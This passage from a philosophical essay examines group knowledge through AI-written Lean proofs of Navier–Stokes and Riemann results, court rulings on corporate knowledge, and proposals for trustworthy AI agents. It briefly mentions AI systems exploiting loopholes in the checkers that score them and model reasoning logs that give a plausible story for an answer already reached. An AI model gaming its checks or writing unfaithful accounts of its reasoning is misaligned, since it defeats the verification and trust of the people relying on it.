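Gorenstein and his colleagues also wanted to preserve the proof. He warned in 1983 that it could become "lost to the living world of mathematics", and Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." On Bird's account, a community still knows a published theorem after its authors have died. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell agree that writing down unwritten results protects knowledge of the theorem, but they add that print cannot preserve the authors' skill. If nobody had that skill, mathematicians might still know that the list is complete, but they would no longer understand the proof or be able to fix it.

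### Lean and the ten thousand agents

Axiom wrote its version in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already accepted.

A human reader who misses one error in every thousand pages is more likely to miss an error in a longer proof. Lean checks every step with the same program, so most of the risk is that the program has a fault or that someone has written down the wrong theorem. Neither risk grows much with the length of the proof.

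In September 2026 OpenAI used Lean to check its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others that they need not. Agents exchanged messages only within their own group. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later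 it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

While working on this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them all. But OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose as well as in Lean, and a mathematician can follow it without knowing which agent had which idea or how many attempts failed.

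The agents did much better than those in the hidden-profile tests, where groups of seven gained almost nothing from discussion. One likely reason is that any agent can check a proof step once another has proposed it, whereas a group can't use the fact that a dam is about to release water until the one agent who knows it shares it. The agents working on proofs also ran on the same model, so they gained mainly by doing more computation, as Hugh's copies did, and not by pooling different facts.

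Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a flow with unlimited speed out of infinitely many smooth layers, though the force they needed was not smooth. The mathematical community therefore supplied part of the grounds for the solution, whatever one concludes about the agents.

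### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

There was a written proof to read in the Navier–Stokes case, but not in the case of the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he released it only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, by Torres (2026), he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

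The next day, in a joint statement, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced "full confidence" in the proof. The two organisations that support their work, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). It applies four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

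One test is whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. The test is easy to pass for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

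The code must also compile, meaning that a computer can process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof.

Then someone has to check that the code proves the intended statement and not a different one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. For the Riemann proof, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.

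The last test is whether the proof relies on a fault in the checker. Lean has already had one such fault, and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in the systems that score them. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is sound.

People still have to read the statement being proved, and for the classification of finite simple groups they had not finished doing so. Buzzard wrote that Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, since a statement that left a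 group off the list would be false and so impossible to prove. But it is no evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in any simple group, which would make the theorem trivial.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

A mathematician who read and believed the joint statement on 21 November knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because she had excellent reason to believe the statement and it was correct. If she downloaded the code, which consists of 175,187 files according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), she also had the proof and could have a computer check it again. But she would still not have known why the hypothesis is true. To understand that, she would have to grasp the main ideas well enough to explain how they lead to the conclusion, and perhaps to use them elsewhere.

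Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a second Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof's size, not counting anything already in a shared library of known results, is a large part of what makes it hard to understand. An AI can make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument that the right definitions would let it state once. Sernau's version suggests that much of the original's length was avoidable. Still, a proof of 76,000 lines can be short enough to read and remain hard to understand, and Letovsky allows that criteria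 other than size may matter.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that part of a proof's purpose is to give understanding. For most of history, mathematicians have produced proofs that others could grasp, discuss and pass on. Readers of such a proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle each of them can check the proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust one another in practice. The usual explanation of why these proofs work anyway is that someone could turn them into formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to ask what they want from a proof.

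They are right that 17 million lines of code give nobody any insight, but their argument about justification is weaker. No one person could check the classification either, and its intelligible proof contained a false step that the formal one does not. If "in principle" allows a person unlimited time, she could also check the Lean code by hand. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, the original would take her more than 22 years and Sernau's version about five weeks. Both would take longer in practice, because a single line can call on an automatic procedure with many steps. She would then have checked every step without relying on anyone, but might understand as little as the delegates who translated a Portuguese sentence in the stadium. Checking a proof for oneself is therefore different from understanding it, and only understanding is missing here.

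In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, writing about a computer-assisted proof, held that a mathematician must be able to look over a proof as a whole. By this standard nobody has proved the classification, so we must accept that, drop the standard, or let a community meet it together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell prefer the last option, with different people looking over different parts and some seeing how the parts connect. The Riemann proof did not meet even this relaxed standard when Alpöge released it, because no community of people understood its parts.

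The mathematician Benjamin Friedman sets a stricter standard in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but says that this is "basically an appeal to authority" and that he does not know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He follows Descartes, who would accept nothing that he could doubt. For example, if you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you fail, and become convinced that two is the most there can be. Lean challenges every step as a sceptic would, but its certificate does not change how you picture the problem.

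This describes well what mathematicians are trained to do, but it is too high a standard for knowledge. Friedman grants that it would be impractical for most subjects. Even within mathematics, it would mean that the many mathematicians who have cited the classification did not know the theorem they were using, and would not have known it even if the 1986 proof had been correct. "Authority" is also a slightly misleading word for Lean. Accepting a cancer researcher's word requires trusting her honesty and competence, while someone who runs five independent checkers on a file relies on them more as an engineer relies on gauges. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test, which is seldom so easy outside mathematics. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis have not run the checkers, though, and Friedman is right that their belief depends on trusting those who did.

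### Whether a group knows the Riemann proof

On the summative view, the mathematical community knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because many of its members do. Lackey's account implies the same, since the operative members justifiedly believe it and sharing all their evidence would only strengthen the case. Gilbert's account fits unusually well. In the joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof in the first person plural, and a maintainer who denied it the next day while speaking for Lean would invite a rebuke. But the maintainers also believe it individually. The logic of distributed knowledge adds nothing, because every ideal agent in that model already knew the Riemann hypothesis.

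The case is most awkward for Hardwig's suggestion that the community is the real knower. That suggestion was attractive for his 99 physicists because at least one of them understood each piece of the evidence. But nobody understood most of Alpöge's proof on the day he released it. The community had the files, but so did anyone who had downloaded them, and neither understood the proof. If knowing a theorem requires understanding its proof, then nobody knew this one, individually or collectively. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to accept that people can know things vicariously.

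One could instead count the copies of Claude that wrote the code as members of the community. Each presumably handled some part of the argument, as the mathematicians who proved the classification did. If the copies understood their parts, the community would have fragmented knowledge of the proof. That depends on whether a language model understands anything, and on whether a program that people use for a job becomes a member of their group, a question that Nagel's example of Google left open.

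Bird's account could gain the most support from the proof, though not from the theorem itself. Rubinstein reports that the theorems rest on 1,484,729 declarations, which are definitions and intermediate results. Some come from Mathlib and are familiar, but it is safe to assume that nobody has read most of the others. Yet each result among them is true, accessible to anyone who opens the file, and in use, because later steps depend on it. These results were also checked far more reliably than Dr N.'s paper was in peer review. Dr N. understood his own result, but if Bird is right, the community knows hundreds of thousands of mathematical facts that no human has ever thought of.

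A sceptic can give the same answer as for the forty-page report on pesticides, which the root passed on without reading. A mathematician who trusts the file does not thereby know that a particular inequality on line nine million holds. She and the community are, in Lackey's phrase, only in a position to know it. Bird can fairly reply that the inequality, unlike a letter in an unopened envelope, is used in a proof that the community relies on. This makes the lemmas a better example for him than any forgotten paper. But the proof would work just as well if we said only that the lemmas are true and that Lean has checked them.

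## Whether an answer needs a knower to be trusted

A mathematician can rely on the lemmas in the Riemann proof without deciding whether anyone knows them. People rely every day on thermometers, which know nothing. Faulkner mentions that Immanuel Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could tell the time by them, and they could have done so even on a day when Kant himself didn't know the time. If a process nearly always gives true answers, and we have good reason to think so, it seems reasonable to believe its next answer whether or not anybody knows it.

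### Learning from a group that does not know

Philosophers disagree about whether a reader can learn something from a group's report only if the group itself knows it. Faulkner divides their theories according to this question.

In Richard Moran's theory of individual testimony, a speaker who tells you something gives you her word, which she can properly do only if she knows it or justifiably believes it. Miranda Fricker extends this to groups. In her example, a committee reports on the health risks of food additives, and it later emerges that food companies had influenced the committee. Fricker says a citizen who believed the report has been betrayed, because he trusted the committee's word. Faulkner answers that the committee was not writing for this citizen in particular. The citizen may well be angry, but most people read such reports as strangers and can still learn from them.

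Tyler Burge holds that testimony passes on knowledge that somebody already has, so applying his theory to groups also seems to require a group that knows. Faulkner's counterexample is Dr N.'s forgotten paper. Professor O. can learn the result by reading it, although Faulkner thinks that no individual knows it at that point and neither does the community. The example is not decisive, because Dr N. knew the result when he wrote the paper, and a letter can still pass on its author's knowledge after she has died. The police computer's print-out is a harder case for Burge. He could say that the knowledge was spread among the officers, and he gives a similar answer about the teacher who found the fossil. But the teacher drew the inference himself, whereas no officer drew the one about Jimmy.

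Under Lackey's theory of testimony, a reader can learn from a group's statement even if the group does not know it is true. The reader learns from a true statement if it is reliable, she understands and believes it, she has some positive reason to accept it, and she has no undefeated reason to doubt it. A spokesperson who merely passes on other people's findings can make statements that meet these conditions.

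Faulkner thinks reliability is sometimes not enough, because some facts can be known only through a particular kind of evidence. He compares Miller's two newspaper headlines about Einstein, one based on an honest experiment and the other on a fudged one. Since Einstein's theory is true, Faulkner treats the headlines as equally reliable, yet the reader of the one based on the fudged experiment seems worse off. His own account therefore requires the community to have access to the right kind of evidence, for example in a library whose users could understand it, but does not require anyone to know the claim already. According to Uygun Tunç's *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (2023), Ronald Giere's account of collective scientific knowledge also does without a knower, unlike Karin Knorr-Cetina's.

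The two headlines are not equally reliable, however. If Eddington would have discarded whichever plates went against Einstein, the newspaper would have printed the same headline had the full results favoured Newton. Lackey can therefore agree that the reader of the fudged report does not know, just as she says that nobody learns about the orca from a woman who would have reported one even if there had been none. Understood this way, reliability can explain most of what Faulkner uses evidence to explain, and neither account requires the source to know.

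### Good informants

The philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. In Kallestrup's summary, Craig imagines early humans who each need true answers they cannot find alone. Their neighbours differ a great deal in skill, so it helps to have a word for those worth asking. At first the word is tied to the needs of whoever is asking, but it gradually loses this tie and becomes "knows".

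Kallestrup applies this to people who know things because of their role. A lecturer who wants to find out whether the library can afford more logic textbooks should ask the treasurer of the library committee. She does not need to know who the treasurer is, because she can reasonably expect anyone in the post to have the figures and share them. If he does not have them, others can blame him for not knowing something the post requires him to know. Kallestrup therefore distinguishes how well someone performs a role from how well the role is designed, for example whether the treasurer hears about spending in time. In Hugh's tree, the same man fills every role, so if the root is a better informant than a leaf, this can only be because of the role.

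Craig's idea leaves open whether the informant has to be one person, and Uygun Tunç argues that a research collaboration can act as a single informant. Craig's idea explains why people look for a knower, but it does not show that they need one. Kant's walks were useful to his neighbours although he was not informing them of anything, and Fricker allows that people sometimes treat a group in the same way, as a source of information.

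An informant can also do more than a source like this. Because the treasurer understands why the lecturer is asking, he might tell her that there is money for textbooks, but only if she orders them before April. A print-out of the balance would answer her question correctly, but she might still miss the deadline. A well-designed program could warn her too, so this advantage belongs to sources that understand a question, or behave as if they do, and not only to sources that know the answer.

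### Noticing contrary evidence

Kallestrup points out that a layperson can come to know a medical fact by reading it in a reliable newspaper, whereas a doctor who reads the same article may have specialist evidence that casts doubt on it. So if a doctor with that evidence also believes the article, the reader gets some protection that the newspaper alone does not give. Lackey's case of the scientists who came to reject Dr N.'s finding illustrates that an unread result has no such protection.

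In the navigation team on the USS *Palau*, a procedure partly replaces a person's judgment. The plotter marks the ship's position on a chart and compares the depth printed there with the depth a colleague has measured. Even Faulkner's paranoid plotter, who distrusts every depth reading, will report any disagreement between the two. The team can therefore detect this kind of error even if nobody who handles the figures believes them.

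But the procedure detects only the errors that somebody planned for. Suppose the port has rebuilt one of the three landmarks, a lighthouse, half a mile along the coast, and the sea is equally deep at the ship's true and plotted positions. The measured depth will match the chart, so the depth check will miss the error. An officer who believed the plotted position and looked out of the window might see a breakwater where the chart showed open sea, and realise that something was wrong.

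This is a good reason to want somebody who understands what the answer implies, but a weaker reason to want somebody who knows the answer. The root who reports that 2,027 is prime could recognise a counterexample because he understands what a prime is. If he passed on a true statement about quarks that he didn't understand, he might know on trust that it was true but fail to recognise evidence against it. Someone who understood quarks but hadn't yet decided whether the statement was true would be a better safeguard.

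### Answering for mistakes

Someone who gives an answer can be asked to justify it and held responsible if it is wrong. In large medical studies, it can be hard to find anyone able to justify the results and take responsibility for them. Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) begins with the ghostwriting scandals, in which drug companies had articles written and published under the names of academic doctors. Kukla argues that ghostwriting is continuous with normal practice, though most critics treated it as a sharp break. The reason is that decentralised research of the kind medicine values most is in an important sense unauthored, because nobody is in a position to vouch for the whole.

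Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Kukla develop the point for research in many fields. Part of the difficulty is that scientists must constantly make judgments that depend on which mistakes they think are worse. Suppose 200 hospitals test a drug, and doctors at each must decide whether a patient's chest pain counts as a heart attack. Some count every doubtful case because they fear missing a danger, and others count only clear ones because they fear condemning a useful drug. Each policy is defensible, but the published rate of heart attacks then depends on a mixture of policies that nobody chose and no author can justify.

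They suggest that collaborations need a social version of what the philosopher Patrick Suppes called a model of the experiment. It would describe the apparatus and also the collaborators, including their conflicting interests and values and how these affect the methods. With such a model, an outsider could at least find out where the judgments were made. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, calls critics of this sort "Georgetown Alarmists" and reports that they regard accountability as part of what makes something scientific knowledge.

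Readers of a careful but anonymous study could know what it found, even if they had nobody to hold accountable for mistakes. Accountability matters because people who expect to answer for their mistakes tend to make fewer, and because a known source of error can be corrected. Neither benefit requires the accountable person to have known the result. For example, a treasurer who never looked at the accounts is accountable because he did not know what was in them.

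A group can also answer for a claim. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, holds that research teams can be responsible as wholes, and asks whether this frees their members of responsibility. He considers two ways members might still be individually responsible. It would be worrying if they never were, because a team can dissolve as soon as its paper appears, leaving no one to hold responsible.

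### When courts add up what employees know

Courts have had to decide when a group can be held responsible as a knower. In the Bank of New England case, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, each time handing over several cheques, none for more than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above that amount but did not. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and the instruction that let the jury add up what employees knew to determine what the bank knew.

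But the jury did not have to rely only on adding up what employees knew. The offence had to be wilful, and the judge said the bank could meet that requirement if it had shown flagrant indifference to its duties. Adding up facts cannot establish wilfulness, because three employees who each innocently know one part do not amount to one employee who breaks the law on purpose.

For this reason, later courts refused to add up what different employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a civil fraud verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, which had advised the government's nuclear regulator while allegedly hiding conflicts of interest. The trial judge had let the jury combine employees' knowledge even if no single employee knew that the company's claims for payment were false. The law already covered companies that deliberately avoided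 the truth or recklessly disregarded it, and the court held that collective knowledge would extend liability beyond that.

In the same year, the highest court in Massachusetts considered the death of a nursing home resident with dementia who had gone out the front door in her wheelchair and fallen down the steps. She should have been wearing a security bracelet, but the order for it was missing from her treatment sheet. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the home with manslaughter, basing their case on the combined acts and knowledge of several employees. The court held that the company could be guilty only if at least one employee was.

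These decisions are about punishment, so they are only indirect evidence about knowledge. They do show that courts can hold a company responsible without deciding that it knew anything, by asking whether it was reckless or had avoided finding out. They also show that a group which "knows" in the sense of the 1987 instruction can be a very poor informant. If one clerk knows about a withdrawal and another knows the rule, neither can tell an inspector that the bank must report it. Crediting the bank with both clerks' knowledge doesn't help someone who wants a true answer, rather than someone to blame, until a person or a machine combines the two pieces.

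### Two trees with the same record

Two versions of Hugh's tree can show how much a traceable answer is worth. Each has answered 10,000 questions from pharmacists about which medicines are safe to take together, and got 9,900 right. In the first tree, every copy leaves notes, so the root can trace any claim to the study it came from. In the second, the notes disappear as soon as a copy has reported, so the root has only the reports when he answers.

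| Account | Does tracing matter to whether the answer is known, or can be learned? |
|---|---|
| Lackey on testimony | No, because the answers are equally reliable |
| Burge | No, if the copies knew what they reported |
| Faulkner | Yes, because the group must have access to the evidence |
| Bird | No, because both results are available and passed the same checks |
| Lackey on group knowledge | No, unless the lost notes contained contrary evidence |
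| Joint commitment | No, because neither tree has a belief as a group |

On most of these accounts, a pharmacist who believes a true answer from the second tree is as well placed to know it as one who consults the first. This seems right. Most people who know that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 have forgotten how they learned it, and nobody concludes that they no longer know. If Faulkner's condition requires evidence to still exist when the answer arrives, it is too strict.

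Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, would see a difference. Hila separates justification that comes from a reliable source from justification that a person can reflect on, and holds that only the second kind produces knowledge. On Hila's account, someone who cannot assess a claim directly can still meet this standard by consistently assessing how reliable its source is, as a pharmacist does when she examines the second tree's record. Hila adds that people have a duty to look at the grounds themselves within their own field. A pharmacist who relied only on the tree's answers would fail in that duty, but her customers would not.

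The trees differ much more in how easily their users can correct mistakes. Suppose a journal retracts a study that 200 of the answers relied on, and that 60 of the 100 mistakes came from it. Users of the first tree can find and withdraw those 200 answers. Of the remaining 9,800, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Users of the second tree know that some of their answers are unsound but not which ones. They must either accept the old error rate or ask all 10,000 questions again, which is fifty times as much work as rechecking 200.

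An equal record so far does not guarantee equal reliability in future, so a defender of reliability has a good reason to prefer the first tree without claiming that only its answers are knowledge. An observer of the kind that Christiano's ascription universality requires might also trust only the first tree, since her trust depends on how each tree reached its answers. The first root is better because he can reach the grounds for an answer when he needs them, though he need not have read them and, for any particular answer, probably has not.

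### Proposals for trusting AI agents

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research about AI agents that search for information and produce new findings with little human supervision. It sets aside whether such agents have justified beliefs. In a footnote, it takes the view that a system can give justified answers without understanding them, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

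Even so, they do not think a good score on a set of questions is enough. They want agents to meet agreed standards in each field before people use them widely, and to keep their facts up to date. An agent should also be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. It should behave as an honest inquirer would, for instance by admitting what it does not know.

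Marchal and colleagues also propose records that outlast any one conversation. When one agent asks another for information, a log would store the question, the identity of each agent and a summary of how the second produced its reply. If two agents gave conflicting answers, a third could examine both logs to decide between the answers. Such logs would do for a network of agents what Hugh's notes do for the first tree. They would also provide a way to find out who made each judgment, which Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla find missing in medical research. Marchal and colleagues concede that tracking authorship this way could also help people spy on one another.

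The plan has two weak points. First, a log is useful only if it is accurate, and Marchal and colleagues note that the reasoning current models write out is sometimes a plausible story for an answer they had already reached. A false log would be worse than none, because it would lead the pharmacist to withdraw the wrong 200 answers. Second, the third agent is little help if it shares the faults of the other two, as a third copy of Hugh would.

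The proposal is least certain where it would matter most, in fields where agents come to know more than people do. For these cases, Marchal and colleagues suggest judging how the agents reason, by asking whether their claims are plausible, testable and consistent. False claims can easily be consistent, and plausibility depends on what people already believe, so the judgment has to rest mostly on testability.

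### Answers that anyone can check

When a test is easy and conclusive, it does not matter who or what supplied the answer. If a stranger says that 1,763 is 41 × 43, we can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the stranger worked it out, copied it or guessed. Whoever does the multiplication then knows the answer on her own grounds and no longer relies on the stranger, so the example does not show that we can trust a source that does not know. Formal proof makes this kind of checking possible for much harder claims, whatever one thinks of the model that wrote the proof.

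Repeating a calculation with the same method is a weaker check than it seems. If every copy of Hugh stops testing divisors at 40, a thousand runs of the tree won't reveal that 1,763 is divisible by 41, but one person can find this by doing the division. A check must also test the claim people care about, so someone still has to read the statement a formal proof establishes to see whether it matches that claim.

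Many answers take too much work to check individually. Hardly anyone could repeat the experiment with 99 authors, and a pharmacist can't run a trial before each prescription, but she can test a sample. If more than 3 per cent of a tree's answers were wrong, the chance of finding no mistake in 100 answers picked at random would be less than 5 per cent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence about the other answers of the same kind, even if nobody knows them individually. It is much weaker evidence about answers that nobody can check, since they could never have been in the sample. For those, it is worth seeking a source that can show its grounds, and people who understand those grounds well enough to object.
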